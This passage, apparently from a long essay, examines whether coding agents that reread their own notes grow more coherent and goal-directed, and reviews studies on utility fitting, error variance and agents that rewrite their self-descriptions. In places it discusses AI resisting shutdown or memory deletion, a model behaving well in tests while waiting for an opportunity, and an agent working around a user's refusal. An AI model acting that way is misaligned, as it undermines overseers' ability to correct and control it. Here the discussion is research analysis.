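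Wentworth and Lorell list several gaps in the argument. John and David judge each swap by its immediate merits but plan ahead when they sign the contract, which is odd. They might also disagree about which swaps other people will offer, in which case there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both. The value of holding a mushroom pizza might change during the evening as they learn who wants one, so a fixed ranking could go out of date.

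Another problem is that their agent accepts a swap only if it prefers the new option, so it never swaps between options it doesn't rank. Thornley's agent can, provided it doesn't end up with something worse than what it gave up. It could trade a mushroom pizza for the anchovy and then the anchovy for the pepperoni without any contract. Some of the gain therefore comes from being willing to make such swaps, which doesn't require an agent to rank every option.

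This dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AIs that don't resist being shut down. If such an AI stood to gain by completing its preferences, it might remove the property that made it safe. But an agent can have a complete ranking without having a broad aim. The finished ranking of pizzas, for example, is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, which follows no general principle.

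### A pressure of unknown strength

AI Impacts concludes that an advanced AI is under some pressure to become more coherent, and probably more goal-directed too, if it is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with. It adds that the strength of this pressure is unclear, and that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

AI Impacts says that roughly four things must be true for the pressure toward coherence to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency. The likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. The prospect of that loss must move the agent to become more coherent, rather than decide that losing money this way is fine. And the agent must be able to change its own preferences.

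Stored reflection helps most with detection, because an agent that rereads its logs can see that it switched from one plan to another and back. It also gives the agent a limited way to change, since the agent can edit its notes but not its weights. The two conditions about loss are more doubtful. If switching back and forth takes up three of the coding agent's 160 hours a month, that is less than 2% of its time, and the company bears the loss. The agent might also read the log and conclude that careful engineers often change their minds.

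Grace gives several reasons to expect that an agent that became more coherent would usually become more goal-directed too. It would probably resemble its old self with fewer conflicts. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. A more coherent agent would also waste less effort. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities will keep starting and cancelling projects, even if none of the three is trying to thwart the others. And few agents that start out caring about ordinary things like money or clicks would reform themselves into the twitching robot.

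I find this persuasive for agents that already care about outcomes, because it explains how consistency helps them pursue an existing aim. It doesn't explain where a new aim would come from. As far as we can tell, a coding agent mostly cares about the task in front of it. Making it more coherent should make it better at finishing tasks, but wouldn't by itself make it want anything after they were done.

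### Behaviors that predict one another

Money-pump arguments apply only to agents with preferences. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give an account that starts from behavior alone, so it applies directly to heuristics. They wanted to explain why language models can become more accurate without outside feedback, for example when copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question. They also describe their account as a model of reflection in people and AIs.

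A policy, in their simplest case, assigns one behavior to each situation. Its coherence is the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to all of those behaviors together:

χ = log₂ P(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ) = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + …

Coherence can't exceed 0, because a probability can't exceed 1. Its negative, −χ, is roughly the number of bits needed to write the policy down using the model's predictions. Coherent policies are therefore compressible, so coherence is related to the simplicity in Ngo's account.

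Finding the most coherent policy directly would mean comparing every combination of behaviors, so Qiu and colleagues use a standard shortcut, Gibbs sampling. It picks one situation at random, discards the behavior chosen for it, and draws a new one using the model's probabilities given all the other behaviors. It then repeats the process with another situation. To favor coherence more strongly, it raises each probability to a power β and rescales the results to add up to 1. After enough repetitions, each policy comes up in proportion to its joint probability raised to the power β.

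Two of the coding agent's situations are enough to show how this works. In one, a release requires deleting a table, and the agent either waits for permission or deletes it. In the other, a user wants a crash fixed, and the agent either writes a small patch or restructures the module. Suppose the model gives the four combinations these probabilities:

| | Small patch | Restructure |
|---|---|---|
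| Wait for permission | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Delete the table | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A cautious engineer would wait and patch, and a bold one would delete and restructure. Each of these matched pairs has a coherence of log₂ 0.4, or about −1.3, and each mixed pair has a coherence of log₂ 0.1, or about −3.3. Each behavior on its own has a probability of 0.5, so neither situation alone favors caution or boldness.

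Suppose the agent starts with a mixed pair, deleting the table but writing small patches. If it redraws the patch given the deletion, it gets "restructure" with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, which makes it bold in both situations. If it redraws the deletion given the patch, it gets "wait" with probability 0.8, which makes it cautious in both. One redraw produces a matched pair 80% of the time, but which pair depends on which habit the agent reconsiders.

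Memory alone already makes a difference in this example. An agent that chose independently in the two situations would match half the time. If it sees its first choice when it makes the second, it matches 80% of the time. Squaring the weights (β = 2) turns 0.4 into 0.16 and 0.1 into 0.01, so the matched pairs have a share of 0.32 / 0.34, or about 94%. Sharper weights also make the agent slower to leave whichever pair it has reached:

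| Power β | Share of matched pairs | Average redraws before leaving a matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5 |
| 2 | 94% | 17 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 257 |

At one redraw a week, 257 redraws take almost five years. The agent would eventually spend equal time cautious and bold, but at β = 4, an agent that turned bold in January would have about an 82% chance of staying bold all year. Qiu and colleagues warn that pushing too hard for coherence can lock the process into a narrow region before it has explored the alternatives.

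The most coherent combination can also consist of behaviors that aren't the most common in their own situations. In one of their examples, people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability 0.3, while each of the four other possible combinations has probability 0.175. Mayonnaise is less common on each food than either alternative (0.3 against 0.35), but mayonnaise on both is the most common pair. A coding agent might similarly form a unified character from its less common habits.

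Something like this happened when Qiu and colleagues tried the process on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used 16 questions, 12 about science and four from people in emotional difficulty, and ran 2,048 rounds of redrawing. The emotional answers stayed roughly the same, while the scientific ones gradually took on their style. By the end, the model was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose this set-up partly because it showed the effect most clearly, and that two others showed it less consistently. The experiment measured style, and a change in style doesn't mean the model has acquired a goal.

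### Reflective equilibrium and an agent's notes

The end point of this process resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. People reach it by revising their general moral principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two no longer conflict. Qiu and colleagues present their theory partly as a way to make this idea precise for systems that learn.

The example can also include the agent's self-description, as a third situation in which someone asks the agent what matters most to it. Its answer is another behavior, and it should predict the other two. An agent that deletes tables and restructures modules will tend to write something bold about itself, and will then tend to keep deleting and restructuring. Philosophers have worried that when beliefs support each other in this way, the support is circular. The worry is stronger for an agent whose logs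 largely record actions it took by following its notes.

For factual questions, Qiu and colleagues partly answer the worry that a policy could be coherent but false. The model that makes the predictions has learned a great deal about the world, so most falsehoods fit poorly with its other predictions. This works only if the truth is more coherent, as measured by the model, than an average answer. Questions of value, such as whether caution matters more than tidiness, have no comparable fact to settle them. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a well-aligned model to make the predictions, so that misaligned behavior would get a low probability. The agent's aims would then depend on what that model had learned to predict an assistant would do.

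The theory also makes several assumptions that stored reflection doesn't meet. One is that the order of the behaviors doesn't matter, so reading about the deletion and then the patch should leave the agent with the same expectations as reading about them in reverse. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't strictly satisfy this assumption, but argue that the problem is mild when the examples are well mixed. An agent's logs aren't well mixed, since the agent may spend all of March on billing and all of April on security.

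Each redraw is also supposed to take every other behavior into account, but a coding agent sees only what its harness loads, and a search for notes about databases will mostly return notes about databases. The agent could become very coherent within each type of work and remain inconsistent between different types of work, which is close to what the skeptics expect.

Gibbs sampling returns to the same situations repeatedly and replaces the old behavior each time. The coding agent can revise its conclusion about deleting the table, but it can't replace the deletion itself, which stays in the log unless someone removes it. Its situation is closer to another procedure that Qiu and colleagues analyze, in which a model answers one question after another with all its earlier answers in view. When β is 1, this procedure gives the same 80% of matched pairs as before, and the agent's behavior becomes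 only as unified as the model's initial probabilities already implied. Making the behavior more unified requires something else, such as a reviewing process that keeps the most typical conclusion and deletes the rest.

Finally, the theory describes a model influenced only by its own answers, while the coding agent is also influenced by user complaints, failed tests, and engineers' edits to its notes. These could break up a coherent pattern or impose one. When Qiu and colleagues applied the method to school mathematics with a small model, redraws based only on the current answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of poor ones. Drawing half of the new answers from the initial context made the results steadier. Sometimes working without its notes might protect an agent from a similar collapse.

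The theory gives a plausible reason why an agent that rereads its own conduct should become more consistent, but we can't use it to predict how consistent a working agent will become, or how quickly.

### An agent that always refuses

Imagine an agent that refuses every request, and a model that has learned to expect this. The model gives each refusal a probability of 1, and since log₂ 1 = 0, the agent's coherence is

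χ = 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0,

which is the highest possible value. Even a model that didn't expect refusals would soon catch on. If it gave the first one a probability of 1/16, that refusal would cost 4 bits, and the next thousand might cost almost nothing. Nobody can run a money pump on this agent either, because it never accepts a trade.

Yet the agent isn't pursuing a goal. It doesn't try to increase the number of refusals in the world. If someone asked it to help replace it with an agent that says yes to everything, it would refuse, but it would do nothing to stop them.

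An agent with a real goal could easily look less coherent. Suppose it wants the tests to run, but they break in a different way each day, and there are always eight equally good repairs. A model that includes the goal can predict with certainty that the tests will be running by evening, but it gives the agent's actual repair a probability of only 1/8, a loss of 3 bits a day. By this measure, the agent is less coherent than one that does nothing, even though it reliably gets the tests running. A measure of behavior alone can miss the pattern in the results of the agent's actions.

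The refusing agent has no outcome that it favors and no way to predict which of its available actions would bring one about. For it to have a goal, the *u* in the expected utility formula must depend on the state of the code or the company, which rules out Shah's trick of rewarding the agent for whatever it did. For that goal to be a standing aim, the same *u* must still apply when the next task begins.

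Coding agents already have much of what goal-directed behavior requires. Training on long tasks teaches them to predict the effects of their actions and to try something else when the usual method fails, so that they can do what the user wants. They mostly lack an outcome of their own that lasts beyond the request. A note in memory could supply one, such as "I protect the long-term health of this codebase." Whether that outcome becomes a goal depends on whether the agent makes plans to achieve it, for instance by looking for another way to get a module repaired after a user has said no. A note such as "I ask before I delete anything" wouldn't supply an outcome because it describes conduct, and an agent that followed it perfectly would only be a more reliable rule-follower.

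## Evidence on whether reasoning makes models more consistent

Qiu and colleagues' theory leaves open whether reasoning makes real models more consistent. Several groups have measured how well a model's choices fit together, and a few have compared the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning often makes a model's choices fit together better, though not in every model. But when a model reasons for longer than usual, its mistakes vary more from one run to the next. These findings are compatible because the studies measure different things.

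### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, which let them estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other for every pair they tried.

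They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², because a model may value the same thing slightly differently each time. The function predicts that the model will choose *x* over *y* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the outcomes into a probability. If a kayak's average utility is 1 point higher than a parrot's and each has a variance of 0.5, the square root is 1, and the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. Fitting means adjusting all the averages and variances until the predictions match the answers as closely as possible.

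The fit was better for larger models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with the apple, the pear and the quince, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Those models also named their highest-utility option in response to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

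The models gave these answers as single letters, without reasoning first, so any coherence in the answers came from training. This fits Ngo's training route better than his reasoning route. One result is still relevant to what an agent might do after reflecting. When the researchers described futures in which a model's own preferences had reversed, larger models were more opposed to large reversals. That resembles Ngo's conservatism, but disliking a hypothetical change is very different from guarding a memory file.

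Mazeika and colleagues also asked some of their questions after long logs of software work, and the models' utilities hardly changed. So a coding agent's preferences probably don't drift just because its input fills up with code. But these logs were about unrelated technical problems and didn't include the model's own past choices, which an agent reads when it reflects.

### Why a good fit comes cheap

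Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite an argument by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs that one can always fit a utility function to any set of choices. Shah's trick of rewarding an agent for whatever it did is an extreme case. The argument is too strong, as it stands, to count against *Utility Engineering*, because that paper also tested how well its function predicted the models' choices, and the predictions could have been poor. Such predictions still work on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), they were right for 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, averaged over seven models that included GPT-5.4-mini.

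But each held-out choice is between two outcomes that the function has already scored. Predicting these choices well doesn't show what the model would choose if one of the outcomes got slightly better or worse, and agents routinely face such changes in their work.

The fit also depends on how researchers treat a model that answers "A" regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and they have some evidence for it. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it always took the money when the offer rose to $10,000 and always took the car when it fell to $1,000. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) counts answering "A" in both orders as incoherent, whatever the cause.

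Wang and colleagues also addressed the criticism of *Utility Engineering* that models' stated preferences might differ from what they do, as people's often do. They made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding models that strongly favored one position weakened this only to −0.60. But when the tasks came from real occupations, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. At least for occupational tasks, the apparent gain in coherence may mostly reflect weak models that keep picking the same position.

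If a coding agent ships code or waits depending on which note the harness happened to load first, its users can't rely on it, even if the agent is in some sense indifferent between the two. That effect on users matters more than how we label the behavior.

A well-fitting preference ranking may also have little influence on how hard a model works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Wang et al.) tested whether models' preferences could be used to motivate better work and found no reliable effect. People usually try harder to get outcomes they care about. An agent with a standing aim should too, so a ranking that doesn't affect effort is weak evidence of such an aim.

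### One noisy ranking or several tidy ones

Fitting a single utility function treats every inconsistency as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Suppose a model has one ranking and its noise is the same for every option. If it picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, it must pick X over Z at least 70% of the time.

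Nearly every model broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. In one task, which asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. The function in *Utility Engineering* is more flexible than the statistical models this test rules out, because it gives each outcome its own amount of noise, but even that function can't produce a full cycle like this one.

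Chawla and colleagues suggest that the model has several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that a different one may decide each answer. The idea comes from voting theory, where a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A although no single voter does. To say how many rankings a model effectively uses, they compute

*k* = exp( −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ ),

where πᵢ is the share of choices that ranking *i* decides. Two rankings with equal shares give *k* = 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. On the runaway-car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B had a *k* of 4.9, and Gemma 4 31B had a *k* of 1.0. But Gemma 4 31B had a *k* of 3.1 when it judged which of two jokes was funnier.

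This number comes close to measuring consolidation, since an agent that replaced several sets of priorities with one should move toward *k* = 1. It also fits Shanahan's picture of a model that can play many characters. But patchy knowledge can evidently produce several rankings, just as conflicting values can. OLMo 3 7B had a *k* of 4.9 when asked which of two US cities had more people, a question that doesn't involve values. The method also becomes less reliable at around five rankings.

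Changing the task can also change a model's preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. Broad priorities stayed much the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region the model treats as equal to one life in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. When the models compared countries on qualities such as beauty or democracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices between tasks the most and Llama 3.1 8B the least.

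The models in this study showed the same general patterns when they could reason at length before choosing and when they answered immediately, so reasoning didn't remove the influence of the task. A coding agent might likewise conclude after reasoning that it should favor caution while writing documentation and speed while preparing a release.

### When a better outcome wins less often

Ajayi and colleagues designed a test that a utility function can't pass just by summarizing old answers. They turned each of a set of outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder about the economy might run from a deep recession to one that hardly anyone notices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised 35 of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were clearly ordered. This left 100 ladders.

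The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder. For each comparison, the model chose 20 times, ten in each order. Seven steps against one alternative give a curve of seven win rates, and 100 ladders with 30 alternatives give 3,000 curves for each model. A curve is orderly if its win rate never falls from one step to the next:

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇.

For example, the curve 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.55, 0.80, 0.95 fails because the fifth version wins less often than the fourth. A model that prefers a mild recession to some alternative should also prefer a milder recession to that alternative. Neither indifference nor the preferential gaps that Thornley describes can explain such a reversal. An agent that can't rank two options may ignore a small improvement to one of them, but it has no reason to choose the improved option less often.

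When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they nearly always recognized the better one. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 99.0% of those comparisons right, but only 41.3% of its curves were orderly. It could recognize that one version was better than another and still be less likely to choose the better version over a third option.

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning. The table shows the share of curves that were orderly and the share with a statistically reliable upward trend.

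| Model | Orderly, without reasoning | Orderly, with reasoning | Upward trend, without reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

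Reasoning made a large difference in the three GPT models but little in Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, and GLM became less orderly. Model size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models to imitate larger ones may make the small ones more coherent, but they didn't test this.

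These results conflict with *Utility Engineering* less than they seem to. The test is very strict because a single dip makes a curve fail, and most curves came close to some steadily rising line. Position on the ladder also helped predict held-out choices in about 95% of ladders. The models clearly responded to better and worse outcomes, but not reliably enough for us to predict each step from the one before it.

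The right-hand columns show that reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear upward trend in all six models. A flat curve counts as orderly because its win rate never falls. For example, if a model prefers saving a life to any economic recovery, all seven versions of the recovery will lose and the curve will stay at zero. Reasoning may therefore have made some curves orderly by making one side win regardless of the details.

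The flat curves could be a sign of broad priorities. A model that reasons before answering might apply a rule such as "lives before money" where its answer would otherwise have depended on the wording. But a model that had stopped taking the details into account would also produce flat curves, and the published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

Reasoning also helped least on topics where people disagree most. In GPT-5.4, the share of orderly curves rose from 56% to 90% for outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning brings out structure a model already has but doesn't create it where it is missing. This would count against the consolidation view, because an agent most needs to create order where its values conflict. But the evidence is thin. Only one ladder was about religion, compared with four about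 life and species, so the increase for religion was from two orderly curves out of 30 to three.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four older and smaller models and found that reasoning can add a new inconsistency. When asked to explain their thinking before making economic choices, the models generally chose more predictably, but an option's position affected their choices much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63. In Qwen 3 8B, it grew and reversed direction. More reasoning can therefore make a model more decisive without making its decisions depend more on its values.

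### Points in exchange for deletion

A coherent agent should also make sensible trade-offs as the stakes rise. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told eight models to maximize their points in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points. But choosing 3 would also bring a penalty, such as reduced computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 3 had no penalty, but choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers ran each game 50 times at every level.

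If a model cared about being deleted, it might take the 3 points when the threat was mild and settle for 2 when it was severe. Severity had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence. But the researchers found meaningful coherence in only five, where the model adapted to the severity or switched at a clear threshold. They found no trade-off in 26.

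The 26 cases are weak evidence of incoherence, since the prompt told the models to maximize points and always choosing 3 would do that. The unstable switching in nearly half of the combinations is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the models had no settled view about how much shutdown or oversight mattered to them. But the models answered with a single digit, and might have been more consistent if they could have reasoned first.

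The coding agent would face a similar trade-off if someone planned to delete its memory after a release. If it had a lasting goal of protecting the codebase, it should resist more when it had more to lose, and these models rarely showed that pattern. But they had no long-term work to protect, so they had less reason to resist.

### Errors that change from run to run

A model is also inconsistent if it gives different answers to the same question. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 blog post on the "hot mess theory" of AI misalignment reported a survey in which separate groups of respondents ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. If AI follows this pattern, very capable systems may fail by undermining themselves more often than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

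Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this pattern in the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what the researchers call error-incoherence:

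error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose the coding agent attempts the same repair ten times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a particular test and 0 if it fails. If six attempts pass, the average score is 0.6. The right answer is 1, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and variance accounts for 0.24 / 0.40 = 60% of it.

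| Passes out of 10 | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

The measure equals the pass rate when there is a single pass-or-fail test. With many tests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the agent tried again. Hägele and colleagues used this squared-error version for coding and a related probability-based version for multiple-choice questions.

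Across science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, models' errors were less consistent on the questions that took them longer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same open-ended question about being disconnected. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller ones' on easy questions, but about as consistent or slightly less so on the hardest. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

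Critics objected that the measure has little to do with coherent goals. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model can have almost no error and still get a very high incoherence score if variance causes what little error remains. This happens in the last row of the table, where the agent that passes nine times out of ten counts as the most incoherent. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. One commenter added that the best strategy in many games is partly random, so a perfect player would be scored as incoherent.

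A co-author replied in the comments that calling this "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and proposed the more precise term "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a correct answer for comparison, so it can't measure much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

The measure still provides some evidence about goals. Another commenter argued that a capable AI with a wrong objective should usually fail in the same way each time, because it would know which action served that objective. Scattered errors would then be evidence that a model is not such an AI. This argument is reasonable for an AI that pursues its objective openly, but one that behaves well during tests while waiting for a better opportunity could also make ordinary, scattered mistakes.

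Critics have also questioned the link between longer reasoning and more scattered errors. Models write more on harder questions, so difficulty alone could make their errors vary. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had noticeably more scattered errors, although their accuracy was about the same. But a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the difference would come from the question, and any reasoner would show it.

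An attempt may also be long because the model got lost, so a better way to test the effect of reasoning is to let the model reason more. When Hägele and colleagues did this, errors became slightly more consistent, except in Sonnet 4. This agrees with most of the results on ladders. Extra reasoning seems to help a little on average, but an unusually long attempt may mean the model got lost.

### One agent, several kinds of consistency

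All of these findings could be true of one coding agent. It might always rank deadlines, caution and tidiness the same way when asked to compare them in pairs, but become less willing to delay a release when the reason for waiting got slightly stronger. It might also write thirty different patches in thirty attempts at the same repair, with some of them failing. Reasoning could make its priorities clearer without making its patches more alike, because the ranking doesn't determine how to fix a bug.

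The results on ladders are the most relevant to the consolidation view, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same models. These results support the modest claim that thinking about a choice can bring it into line with other choices. *Utility Engineering* shows that training can produce coherence before an agent has reflected on anything. *The Hot Mess of AI* is mainly about failures at tasks, which an agent can have with or without a unified aim. None of these studies tested the models that are now most capable.

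A larger limitation is that every model started afresh each time, so none could write down a conclusion about its choices and read it before making the next one. The experiments could therefore miss a tendency that only builds up over months. They could also make reflection look more beneficial than it is, because a bad conclusion had no way to affect later choices.

Storing past decisions could make each copy of an agent consistent without any extra reasoning, by turning random variation into a fixed bias. Suppose that when a release requires deleting a table, a fresh copy of the coding agent waits for permission 60% of the time and deletes the table without asking 40% of the time. If each copy writes down its first decision as a rule and always follows it, every copy becomes perfectly consistent, but about 40% of them will always delete tables without asking.

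Reviewing more evidence before writing the rule would help. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several independent answers reduced variance but left bias unchanged. If each copy made 31 independent decisions and then adopted the more common choice as its rule, only about 13% would adopt the rule of deleting. But a real agent's decisions stop being independent once it starts reading its own notes, so reviewing more decisions would help less than this figure suggests.

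## Evidence from agents that revise their own self-descriptions

If an agent's notes can stabilize its behavior, the most useful studies are those in which agents write about themselves and later read what they wrote. The few that exist cover tens or hundreds of steps rather than months of work, and they mostly record what the agents wrote, with much less on what they did afterward.

### Twenty-five characters in a desert

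The simulation in *MICROVERSE* (2026) is the closest match to the process in dispute. Ng, Joshi and colleagues put 25 agents, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where they compete for water. Each agent loses water every turn and dies when it runs out. A machine at the center of the map produces a limited supply. The agents can move, search, and talk to, trade with or attack one another. Each plays a character with written values, moral limits, personality and goals. Seven are ruthless, eight are helpful to some degree, and ten fall in between.

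Every agent has two copies of its profile, one fixed and one that it may edit when it reflects. As in *Generative Agents*, an agent reflects when the importance ratings of its new memories add up to a set threshold. The agent sees both copies on every turn, so a sentence it adds could influence everything it does afterwards.

The pilot had nine runs of up to 300 turns, with water supplies running out at three different speeds. Ng and colleagues later reviewed the 111 moral limits that agents had added and found that 27, the largest group, concerned self-deception. Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, wrote "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, who leads a cult, resolved not to use spiritual language to hide a desire for power.

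These additions are poor evidence of consolidation. A rule against rationalizing inaction doesn't determine whether the character should share water or keep it, so the character's habits can still conflict. The rule might make an agent more consistent in another way, by prompting it to notice when it acts against its stated values, as Oblinger expects a deliberatively coherent system to do.

The rating scale may partly explain why the agents wrote so much about their own failings. The instructions suggest rating an empty patch of desert 1, a genuine moral choice 7, and betraying or upholding a central value 10. In the pilot, a reflection started once the ratings added up to 60, so six memories rated 10 were enough. The agent then saw its most important memories, which would often be about moral tests, next to a description of who it used to be. The instructions never mention self-deception,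 but this process encourages the agent to write about falling short.

The agent Hale, whose character is a water trader who charges whatever frightened people will pay, shows how far an agent can revise its self-description. Hale died before its first reflection in six of the nine runs, but in one run it revised its profile five times. It wrote that it had failed its moral limits "through *reorganization*, not through clear choice", and later coined the term "search-theater" for appearing to search without searching effectively. By the end, its profile described it as capable of self-deception, and it had never completed a trade.

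Hale's revisions drew finer distinctions, such as the one between changing its activities and changing its conduct, but didn't merge its values into a broader aim. Hale may have described its failings ever more sharply while carrying on as before, but a trader in this world could easily fail for reasons unrelated to its character, because a trade only happens if two agents stand next to each other and submit exactly matching offers on the same turn.

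A second experiment varied the reflection threshold over 40 turns, with one run at each setting.

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average turn of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 | 10 |

A higher threshold gives agents fewer chances to reflect, so this result mostly confirms that the mechanism works. The 75 agents made only eight revisions in total, possibly because the reflection prompt tells them that most reflections change nothing and that this is the expected outcome. The low total is therefore not clear evidence of strong conservatism in Ngo's sense.

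A few ruthless characters added rules that protect others, though the evidence is thin. In one pilot run, the ruthless group gained nine moral limits overall, but only one when Ng and colleagues merged near-duplicates and counted only limits that protect other people. In the threshold experiment, the gain in such limits was two at each of the lower settings and none at the highest.

The study has other serious limits. It used only one model, and it classified the added rules using keywords and one person's corrections. Agents that died early had no chance to revise anything, and in the pilot runs reported in detail, only three of 75 survived to the end. Most importantly, Ng and colleagues measured changes in text, and they acknowledge that an edited profile doesn't show that the model has acquired a lasting value or changed its actions.

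### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave models much more freedom to edit. Six models could rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. In every round, it drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Depending on the run, the model was given no goal, told to make itself happier, or told to make itself better. There were 54 runs, normally capped at 20 rounds.

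One run looks a lot like consolidation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to make itself happier, wrote a 269-word prompt with headings and bullet points. It expanded the prompt to 371 words, then cut it to 188, 73, 50 and finally eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Its stated reason was that values generate behavior, so instructions for carrying them out are unnecessary. This is close to Ngo's value systematization.

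In the model's tests, the eight words worked as well as the previous 50. But Anthropic had already trained Sonnet to be truthful and curious, so it may have behaved much the same without the longer prompts' instructions.

The other models mostly didn't compress their prompts this way. Grok-4, trying to make itself better, kept adding worthy causes to a list. In one round its only change was to add "health literacy", which it described as a genuine step forward. GPT-5.1, trying to be happier, gave itself more and more permission to feel good, and one of its prompts reached 2,813 words. Gemini 3 Pro invented a series of characters, each of which criticized the one before. Its Gardener rejected the Weaver because a tapestry doesn't grow, and the next character found the Gardener's responsibilities burdensome. Old characters returned every four or five rounds, so the revisions didn't reach reflective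 stability.

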